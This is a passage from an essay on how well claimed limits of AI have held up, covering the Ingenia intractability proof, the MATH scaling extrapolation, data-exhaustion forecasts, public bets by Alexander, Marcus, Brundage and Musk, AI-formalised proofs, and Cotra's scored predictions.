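The most ambitious proof is about learning to behave like a person. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free samples from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them, and can use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no larger than some fixed size, such that

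Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation drawn from D, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those a person might show in s, and n is the length of the longest description of a situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. Ingenia therefore has to beat random guessing by only a little, and the method doesn't have to succeed every time.

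The proof that no fast method exists works by contradiction:

1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels. Either a small, fast program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to tell which.
2. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved this problem NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would also give fast solutions to a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.
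3. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if it kept failing, the second.
4. Perfect-vs-Chance would then have a fast solution, so Ingenia can't have such a method.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even a coherent part of one. They call present systems decoys.

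Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in step 3. D stands for human behaviour in the explanation, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, because the samples come from Perfect-vs-Chance rather than from people. A method that learned well from human behaviour might fail on those samples, and then there would be no contradiction. The theorem does establish that no fast method learns from every such distribution, but computer scientists had known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn.

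Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With no other change, the proof would rule out learning to classify those photographs, which a neural network did in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess. A learning method with a suitable inductive bias can exploit such structure, as the networks that learned ImageNet did. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that behaviour fitting this definition is hard to learn. One possible argument is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including algorithms that are practically impossible to work out from their outputs. But if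 the data included what people wrote on the paper, learning might become easy. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof leaves open whether human-like AI is learnable.

The theorem's low bar creates another difficulty. If the theorem covered ordinary conversation, no practical method could do even slightly better than random strings at producing replies a person might give. Chatbots produce such replies nearly every time. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that current systems look impressive, but say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If passing a test only ever shows that the test was too easy, no result can count against their claim.

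The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, and it gives no value of n at which a forecaster should expect to see failures. It therefore gives no way to test the possible reply that today's successes may involve simple situations, where n is small, and that failures may start with more complex ones.

### A conjecture that fell

Step 2 also assumes that P ≠ NP, which is unproved. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly also has a fast algorithm for finding them, and NP-hardness would not make Ingenia's task intractable. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. Nearly all experts expect P and NP to differ, so this is a weak objection to the Ingenia theorem. However, a related assumption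 with wide support has just turned out to be false.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that for some positive constant c, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. ETH was a very well-worded barrier claim because a single faster algorithm would refute it beyond dispute.

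In October 2026 OpenAI announced such an algorithm. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time is roughly 2 to the power of

n · log log n / √(log n),

up to a constant in the exponent. This grows more slowly than cn for every positive c, so ETH is false, along with a stronger version known as SETH. Both OpenAI and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, come with computer-checked proofs. Other researchers soon posted simpler ones.

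Many hardness results depended on ETH or SETH. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm could find k people in a large network who all know each other much faster than by trying every group of k. That may still be true, but the refutation of ETH removed the support for it. The refutation doesn't affect NP-hardness, and it doesn't provide a faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, where the best algorithms still take about 2ⁿ steps.

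So the Ingenia theorem still holds as mathematics, but it doesn't by itself establish the paper's claim that learning would need an "astronomical" amount of resources. If P and NP differ, the time needed to solve an NP-hard problem must eventually grow faster than any polynomial, but that alone doesn't make the growth exponential. Researchers who wanted to say how fast it grows usually assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

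The new algorithm has no practical use either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Engineers had been solving many large real-world SAT problems for years while theorists believed in ETH, because those problems had structure that their programs could use. Theorems about growth rates can therefore make a forecaster too optimistic or too pessimistic unless someone works out the numbers for inputs of realistic size.

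Fortnow's own record is a warning about predictions in this field. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. By November 2026, as he admits on Computational Complexity, AI was finding the proofs itself. He has given up predicting what it will prove next, but still believes that settling P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. The achievement in that claim is clear, though people could argue about what "on its own" means.

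### 10³⁵ parameters

Deriving a limit from a trend line takes only a few measurements and the assumption that the pattern will continue. In a well-known example, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. They trained four sizes of GPT-2 on mathematics and tested them on the problems.

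| Parameters | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 out of 20 problems, or 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that, "assuming a log-linear scaling trend", models would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach that score, which they called impractical.

A line through the first and last rows reproduces the paper's figure. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points as the model became 15 times larger, or about 1.28 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the 33.1 points from 6.9% to 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases. Multiplying 1.5 billion parameters by 10²⁶ gives roughly 10³⁵.

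The calculation extrapolates very far from a small difference. With 5,000 test problems, a real gain of 2.5 points could plausibly have appeared as the observed 1.5 by chance. A gain of 2.5 points would have given about 10²⁵ parameters, ten billion times fewer but still impractical. Sampling error therefore doesn't explain what happened next.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on it at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *ai forecasting one year in*, reports that they predicted 12.7% for 2022 and a little over 50% for 2025, which he had found surprisingly high. The actual score for 2022 was 50.3%, published on the day the question closed. A separate group, which he paid about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score, had given only about a 25% chance that it would exceed 50.3%.

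The score came from Google's Minerva, which had 540 billion parameters. According to the trend line, even a lower score would have required about 2 × 10²³ times as many. Google made Minerva by training an existing language model further on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its working, answered each question many times and gave the most common answer. With only one answer per question, it scored about 34%.

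The trend line would hold only if everything except size stayed the same, and the 2021 paper already contained evidence that other things mattered more. Training on extra mathematics problems had helped the smallest GPT-2 do about as well as a model 130 times its size. But when the largest GPT-2 wrote out a solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that one mistake derailed the rest of the solution, much as LeCun later argued. They added that writing out steps might help once models became more reliable, which it did within about a year.

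The paper stated the assumption behind its 10³⁵ figure and concluded that the field needed new algorithms. Minerva's success owed a lot to methods that Hendrycks and colleagues hadn't used, so it would be unfair to call the figure a failed prediction. They also wrote that using bigger versions of the same models wouldn't solve MATH in the foreseeable future. This may well have been true, but nobody will test it, because companies that build bigger models improve everything else at the same time. A claim about scale alone can therefore be correct and still mislead a forecaster. At least one person told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

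The following year, Steinhardt instead made his forecast by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each would add. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range. In *ai forecasting two years in* (2023), he checked his reasoning as well as the result. He had identified most of the causes but had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. Some of the gain also seems to have come from a training step meant only to tidy the solutions' format. Soon afterwards, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by running code, and people disagreed about whether that would count, because the human test-takers had worked without calculators.

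Progress beat the forecast on MATH, but it doesn't always do so. Steinhardt commissioned predictions for four benchmarks, and on one of them, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, progress was somewhat slower than the forecasters expected.

### When the text runs out

Another trend line concerns the supply of training data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text people have written and when growing training sets would use it all. The first version projected that high-quality text, such as books and news, would probably run out before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The 2024 revision covered all public text written by people, and projected that training sets would match the whole supply between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models. Overtraining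 means improving a small model by training it on extra text, which developers do because small models are cheap to run.

If the supply is S, the largest training set today is D, and training sets grow by a factor of g each year, the text lasts for

ln(S / D) / ln(g)

years. Suppose that training sets grow 2.5-fold a year. Finding ten times as much text then postpones the date by only two and a half years, so even a large error in the estimated supply matters less than one might expect. The growth rate matters more. At 1.5-fold a year, the same discovery would buy almost six years.

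The date forecast in 2022 for running out of high-quality text has passed, but it is hard to tell whether the prediction came true. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train models about as well as books and other curated text, which blurred the distinction the prediction relied on. Developers can also stretch the supply by repeating text. The range of dates forecast in 2024 has only just begun. Outsiders may not know when the largest training sets reach the limit, since the leading companies rarely disclose what they train on.

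Progress has continued, and the results on SAT and the Riemann hypothesis came in the first year of that range. This is consistent with Villalobos and colleagues, who described running out of text as a bottleneck and suggested that developers might get around it by using data that models generate, by applying what models learn in fields where data is plentiful, or by getting more out of each word. People who cite their dates as the end of progress also assume that none of these alternatives will work well enough. As with sample efficiency, that assumption already looks wrong for mathematics and programming but is more plausible for work that computers can't check.

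## Bets and dated task lists

People who disagree about a barrier can argue for years without noticing that they mean different things by it. To bet on it, they have to agree in advance on what counts as success, who decides, and when. Several people have made such bets or published dated lists of tasks, and some wording that seemed clear at the time turned out to have two readings.

### Five pictures

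In 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw a picture from a written description, but it muddled complicated requests. If someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, the lipstick might end up on the astronaut. It lacked compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such problems. A reader called Vitor thought they showed that DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and wrote that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", or about as hard as building a general intelligence.

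They bet $100 on it that June. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms, which used five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick
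- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model and have it draw ten pictures for each prompt. He would win if at least three of the five prompts each produced at least one picture that was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
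| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | the same pictures | 1 of 5 | staff at Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, and Gwern agreed |

Alexander announced in September 2022 that he had won a three-year bet in three months. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge had his team grade the pictures. They accepted the cat, but found that the llama's bell looked more like a globe, the farmer didn't look much like a farmer, and the basketball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025, there was little dispute when GPT-4o got all five pictures right on the first try, although Gwern had to allow for a yellow tint in the picture before calling the ball red.

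The rules required much less than reliability, and GPT-4o did far better than it needed to. Suppose a model gets each prompt right in only 10% of its pictures. It then has a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten pictures right for a given prompt, and a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts, so it would probably have won Alexander the bet.

Alexander's original forecast, that the problems would go away within months, did worse than his bet. After he withdrew his claim about Imagen, the first pictures that passed three prompts by his own count were from December 2024, two and a half years after the bet. The bet couldn't expose this error because its deadline was three years away. It also couldn't test Vitor's explanation, since a correct picture doesn't show whether the model has an internal model of the world.

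### Marcus's objection

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet. He objected that Alexander had described it as a bet on whether AI would "master image compositionality" and then treated five pictures as proof of mastery.

Marcus had thought it a stupid bet from the start, because developers can always create extra training data for a known problem. These prompts had been public for three years. He also argued that a few outputs reveal little about how a system works, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same picture. He had made the main point to Alexander in June 2022, when he wrote in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that it matters whether "the general phenomena" can be reproduced, not the particular strings he and Davis had tested.

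To show that the phenomenon persisted, Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five figures on a stage in a set order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding up a donkey, and a doctor with a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. The first picture had a man with both arms, a bear with two heads, and a bicycle with one wheel. GPT-4o also failed on other prompts, particularly ones about parts and wholes, and misread its own pictures when he asked it to find the errors. He collected half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

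Contamination was a fair worry, and Alexander should have tried some new prompts of the same difficulty. Marcus did try one, asking for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which is much like the farmer in the cathedral. GPT-4o drew it correctly, which counts against Marcus. The prompts it failed were new but also harder, with more characters and some very odd bodies, so either novelty or difficulty could have caused the failures. Alexander reports asking for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o got the picture wrong even though most of those pieces came from the old prompts, which suggests that the number of details mattered more than their novelty. Alexander compared the problem to a person trying to remember a long request after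 hearing it once, and expected it to go away when models could draw a picture in stages and check each stage against the prompt.

Marcus was right on the larger question of whether GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. He then predicted that such counterexamples will "still be easy to find" at the end of 2027, because large language models (LLMs) have built-in limits. This prediction is better than most barrier claims because it includes a date and a cause. "Easy" is vague, but it could be defined by his own search, which found six failures obvious to a teenager within an hour. If a similar search in December 2027 takes a week, the prediction will have failed. He would also need to say whether a system that plans its picture and checks it with code still counts as an LLM, since his 2022 essay exempted language models combined with symbolic programs.

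In that essay, Marcus also offered Alexander a bet about GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He said that with unrestricted access, he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of bad physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He left the terms open. Nearly any system will produce lots of failures if two experts spend a day looking for them, so he could hardly have lost. The essay also says that GPT-4 might make fewer howlers per attempt than GPT-3, and a bet on that rate would have tested whether it did.

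### Five tasks for Musk and ten for Brundage

Marcus's other bets use lists of tasks. At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would most likely arrive by 2029. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report that Marcus offered to bet $100,000 and drew up five tasks with Davis: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn mathematicians' proofs into a form a computer can check. To count as AGI, a system would have to do at least three of the five. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, others raised the pool to $500,000, and Musk didn't answer.

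In December 2024 Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and AI has to manage eight of them by the end of 2027. The list leaves out physical tasks such as cooking.

| Level | Task | Wording that judges must interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, summarise it and answer questions about it | "know when to laugh" |
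| Ordinary adult | Answer questions about new novels | "reliably" |
| Ordinary adult | Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in *The New York Times* | "engaging" |
| Ordinary adult | Learn the basics of a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | "almost any" game |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing a case | in how many briefs? |
| Expert | Write over 10,000 lines of code from a plain description | "bug-free" |
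| Best humans | Write prize-winning books, both fiction and non-fiction | "Pulitzer-caliber" |
| Best humans | Write prize-winning screenplays | "Oscar-caliber" |
| Best humans | Make major scientific discoveries | "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" |
| Best humans | Convert proofs for checking by computer | "arbitrary" proofs |

If Marcus loses he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses he gives $20,000. At those odds Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Both have promised to donate their sums anyway, so in practice the winner picks the charities. In an early forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Brundage a 17% chance. The same page shows forecasters giving a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's achievements before 2030. Musk ignored a bet on essentially those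 terms, so by the forecasters' estimate he passed up a very good bet.

Under the rules of the Brundage bet, a panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, and may take months and consult anyone. The panel will ask whether a task is feasible with modest resources, so a task can count even if no company has done it. The bet suggests a limit of a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The rules allow some tailoring to individual tasks, but not ten completely separate systems.

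Four of the five tasks from 2022 are on the new list. A system that could do only those four would have won Musk the first bet, but it would score four out of ten in the second. AI had not met the first version when Marcus wrote the second, so he hadn't moved the goalposts in the usual sense. Still, the second list requires a good deal more for a system to count as AGI, and Marcus set the terms of both.

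Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026) that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks, but he didn't go through them one by one. The last four matter most, because a system that does the first six still needs two of them to reach eight. AI's writing is still poor, so Brundage's best chance of reaching eight is through proofs and discoveries.

### Twenty papers out of twenty

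Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the word "arbitrary", Marcus and Brundage made the task easier. The AI now has to formalise all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. Each paper may use only theorems and definitions that existing formal libraries contain, or that someone can connect to those libraries by reading at most N further pages, but Marcus and Brundage never gave a value for N.

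Two days after Marcus wrote "approximately zero", Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, an Imperial College London mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise a more modern proof, compiled the code and confirmed in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof checks out. He wrote that mathematicians learned essentially nothing from it about the theorem, which hardly anyone doubted, but a lot about what machines can now formalise.

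A larger project followed in October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Company staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result is 43.1 million lines long. The project found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and had to resolve them.

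Either project is much harder than formalising one typical paper. But the companies picked the theorems, while the bet requires success on every paper in a varied set. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would get 20 out of 20 only 36% of the time. Two research projects come closer to the bet's format. *Paper2Lean* (2026) tried 20 papers, all in mathematical optimisation. *Beyond the Library* (2026) formalised the main theorems of seven papers, but only two of the proofs were complete. The other five assumed well-known theorems from elsewhere.

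The cost limit is probably not an obstacle. The Fermat proof used about 6 billion output tokens, according to *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. That output would cost less than a million dollars at any price below $167 per million tokens, though the text agents read adds to the cost. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant. Axiom's project exceeded the limit on people. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, and the four core ones alone would have used almost 14 person-weeks if they worked throughout the 24 days. However, they were formalising hundreds of articles, and the bet requires 20.

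The rule about existing libraries makes the task easier, and more so as the libraries grow. Cabannes (2026), in *AutoformBench*, compared leading models on 341 formalisation tasks from 24 advanced sources and found that success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and lemmas. The amended task mostly excludes papers that require this. AI is also extending the libraries. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* adds a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, so papers that were too advanced for the test in 2024 may now qualify. The terms of the bet don't specify which date's libraries count.

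A harder problem for the judges is checking that the formal statement means the same as the statement in the paper, because Lean only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, found that many of the formal and informal versions in a large release from OpenAI differed "in subtle or significant ways". This check was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because Lean's library already contained the statement, but it can be very difficult for recent papers. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, formalised the statements of 50 main theorems by hand, without proofs. That covered only about 20% of what the journal had published since 2020, as Xena's *The Annals Challenge* notes, because many theorems mention objects that nobody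 has yet defined in Lean.

On 2 September Marcus could reasonably have said that AI hadn't done the proof task. But the panel has to decide whether the task is feasible, and it is now much harder to say that it isn't. Avigad and colleagues complain that the Fermat code probably has little lasting value, since mathematicians want formal proofs they can reuse and learn from. That is an important objection to how companies do this work, but the bet only requires something a computer can verify.

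### A Nobel-calibre discovery

A result on 3-SAT, the logic problem behind the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is also a strong candidate for the discovery task. Anthropic's paper reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its faster algorithm on 16 October with no human input. People had posed the question in 1999, but otherwise it is hard to imagine less human involvement. Refuting an assumption behind a large body of work is a fair example of shifting a paradigm within theoretical computer science.

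There is no Nobel Prize for computer science or mathematics, though, and the algorithm has no practical use. A judge who thinks "scientific" means finding out about nature would reject all the mathematical results of autumn 2026, while one who takes "Nobel-caliber" as a measure of importance might accept several of them. The word "scientific" supports the first reading, but nothing in the bet rules out the second. The bettors could have settled this in 2024 by adding a sentence on whether mathematical results count.

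"Little or no human involvement" may also cause disputes. Avigad and colleagues report that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem angered mathematicians, partly over where the ideas came from and who deserved credit. If a model builds on ideas that people had just worked out, the panel will have to decide whether their work counts as human involvement.

The cost limit leaves open how to count failed attempts. OpenAI announced in the summer that it had solved ten problems for under $2,000 each, all with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. At that price, a million-dollar budget pays for 500 attempts. If the panel lets the budget cover all of them, a system could fail at 499 and still deliver a discovery within the limit.

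### Musk's dates

Marcus's essay of September 2026 is mainly about Musk, and its charge is that Musk repeats a prediction with the date pushed back. The record is a little more complicated:

| Musk's prediction | Made in | Due by |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | May 2022 | 2029 |
| AI smarter than any one human | 2024 | around the end of 2025 |
| AI superhuman at anything digital | August 2026 | end of 2027 |
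| AI better than people in all fields | September 2026 | end of 2027 or 2028 |

Musk became more optimistic between his first two predictions. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus responded to the 2024 prediction by offering a bet, which another investor raised to $10 million. No human-superior AGI had appeared by the end of 2025. Musk made a third prediction in August 2026 without mentioning the second, and within weeks he had added a year, as Mehta reports in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars against both the 2024 and the August 2026 predictions and got no reply.

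The wording changed along with the dates. "Smarter than any one human" has no agreed test. "Anything digital" is better, because a single digital task at which people still beat AI in January 2028 would refute it. But it leaves out physical work, so it is narrower than the prediction that failed. This is an optimist's version of a moved claim. Forecasters are entitled to change their dates, but unless they say that the old date was wrong, and why, nobody can tell whether they learned anything.

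The missed date is a better argument than Musk's silence about the bets, which is weaker evidence than Marcus suggests. A million dollars matters so little to Musk that he might ignore the offer whatever he believed.

### Cotra's pairs

Cotra scored her own predictions, as Marcus wants Musk to do. In January 2026 she published two predictions for the year in each of five areas, one for a task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing and one for a task she put at about 20%. She marked them in August in the Planned Obsolescence post.

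| Area | 80% task | August 2026 | 20% task | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | Slay the Spire 2, like a top player with 50 hours' practice | not done |
| Logistics | a birthday party for about 20 children and adults | unclear | a wedding for 100 | not done |
| Video | a 4-minute story with two characters | close | a film of over 10 minutes that could pass for a festival entry | not done |
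| Making games | a simple two-hour visual novel | probably done | a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | not done |
| Mathematics | the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | done | a paper fit for a top journal | ambiguous |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, about four of the first group and one of the second should come true by the end of the year, and in August the scores were on track to match. She thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. Ten predictions are too few to show much about whether she is well calibrated. Even if each 80% task really had an 80% chance, and the tasks were independent, all five would come true about a third of the time.

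The paper was the hardest task to judge. Cotra had asked for one written "from scratch" that could get into a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, so she announced that her prediction had failed. Several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly about the mathematics, so she decided that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit". An example from later that month shows how much the verdict can depend on whether the mathematics or the writing is judged. Quanta Magazine describes a nearly 100-page paper, written with Claude, on whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a question many mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written".

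The birthday party prediction was unclear for a different reason. It set no budget and didn't say whether AI had to have organised a party or only be able to. Cotra couldn't find a documented case, but she thought an agent might manage it if someone spent more on the set-up than a child's party is worth. The Marcus–Brundage bet covers both points. For the visual novel, it was doubtful whether the "one paragraph prompt" condition had been met. There were games on sale advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but their makers had probably gone back and forth with the AI many times.

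Cotra had two AI models, Fable and Sol, do much of the checking, and they sometimes disagreed. Fable thought the party had probably happened somewhere and at first counted the video as done. When Cotra asked for specific videos, the best examples were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. A rule requiring someone to produce an example would have prevented Fable's mistake.

In a footnote, she says she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that she thought this also made them easier for AI than other work. That is plausible, since developers can most easily train a model on tasks with a clear test of success. A list of only such tasks will therefore tend to exaggerate how much AI can do, however well they are worded. Marcus's task of writing a prize-winning novel is hard to judge, but dropping it would leave out a kind of work at which AI is still weak.

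## Which kinds of claim informed forecasts

A result is informative about a claimed barrier when it is much more or much less probable if the barrier exists than if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio measures this. If sceptics and optimists both expect AI to fail at a task this year, its failure gives neither side a reason to change its mind. A forecaster may therefore learn almost nothing from a bet, even when its terms make the winner clear.

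### Expected information

Suppose a forecaster thinks a barrier has a 50% chance of being real and considers two claims based on it. Claim A is that no model will answer 90% of a new, unpublished set of questions about everyday objects within two years. Claim B is that no model will write a prize-winning novel in that time. The probabilities in the first two rows are invented, and the rest follow from them.

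| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI does the task if the barrier is real | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that AI does the task if it isn't | 60% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a success | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Belief in the barrier after a success | 8% | 33% |
| Belief in the barrier after a failure | 70% | 53% |
| Expected information | 0.28 bits | 0.014 bits |

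The beliefs come from multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. Starting from even odds (1 to 1), a success on claim A gives odds of 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%.

The last row combines both outcomes. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. Expected information is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the result. For claim A, a success has a 32.5% chance and leaves 0.39 bits, while a failure has a 67.5% chance and leaves 0.88. The average is 0.72, so the forecaster can expect to gain 0.28 bits. Claim B offers about a twentieth of that, mostly because the likely result, a failure, hardly changes anything.

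Making the task harder doesn't help. Suppose AI had a 0.1% chance of succeeding if the barrier was real and a 2% chance if it wasn't. A success would cut belief in the barrier to 5%, but success is so unlikely that the expected information from the test is only 0.008 bits.

### From the barrier to the forecast

Most forecasters care about a barrier because they want to predict something else, such as when general AI will arrive. Suppose our forecaster gives general AI by 2040 a 10% chance if the barrier is real and a 30% chance if it isn't, which comes to 20% overall. A success on claim A raises this to 28%, and a failure lowers it to 16%. If the test provides evidence about general AI only through the barrier, it gives an expected 0.015 bits of information about general AI. On average, the test would remove 28% of the forecaster's uncertainty about the barrier but only 2% of the uncertainty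 about general AI.

Chess is the classic case. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a history of the field in which young AI scientists of the 1950s and 60s believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. If they had been right, Deep Blue's win would have been overwhelming evidence that general AI was near. The win refuted the claim that no machine would beat the world champion, but by then it provided little evidence about anything except chess. The Winograd schemas turned out to have a similar weakness.

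Predictions about AI capabilities can also be only weakly linked to what people care about when they are worried about AI's dangers rather than its arrival date. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which worried people and sceptics looked together for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux. The worried group's main cruxes concerned alignment, meaning whether AI systems have the aims their developers intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. A worried person and a sceptic could therefore agree completely about which benchmarks AI will pass and still disagree just as much about the danger.

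### Forty limitations

In 2019 and early 2020, just before GPT-3, the Oxford researcher Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about the limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The experts included computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians. Cremer's prepared questions included what deep learning would never be able to do. Together the experts named 40 limitations that might keep deep learning from matching average adults at the thinking most jobs require.

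Cremer deliberately didn't ask for probabilities. Earlier surveys had shown how much experts disagreed about dates but not why, and she wanted their reasons. Optimists and pessimists turned out to be appealing to the same five open questions:

- whether networks form abstract representations
- whether the way they generalise is a reason for optimism
- whether they can and must build causal models that explain their surroundings
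- whether the ability to plan will emerge from training in complex enough environments
- whether they need to learn by intervening in the real world

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) briefly defines 34 of the limitations, restated as abilities that AI would need. None of the definitions includes a score or a date. They can be sorted by whether they imply a test, though people would disagree about some.

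| Does the definition imply a test? | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
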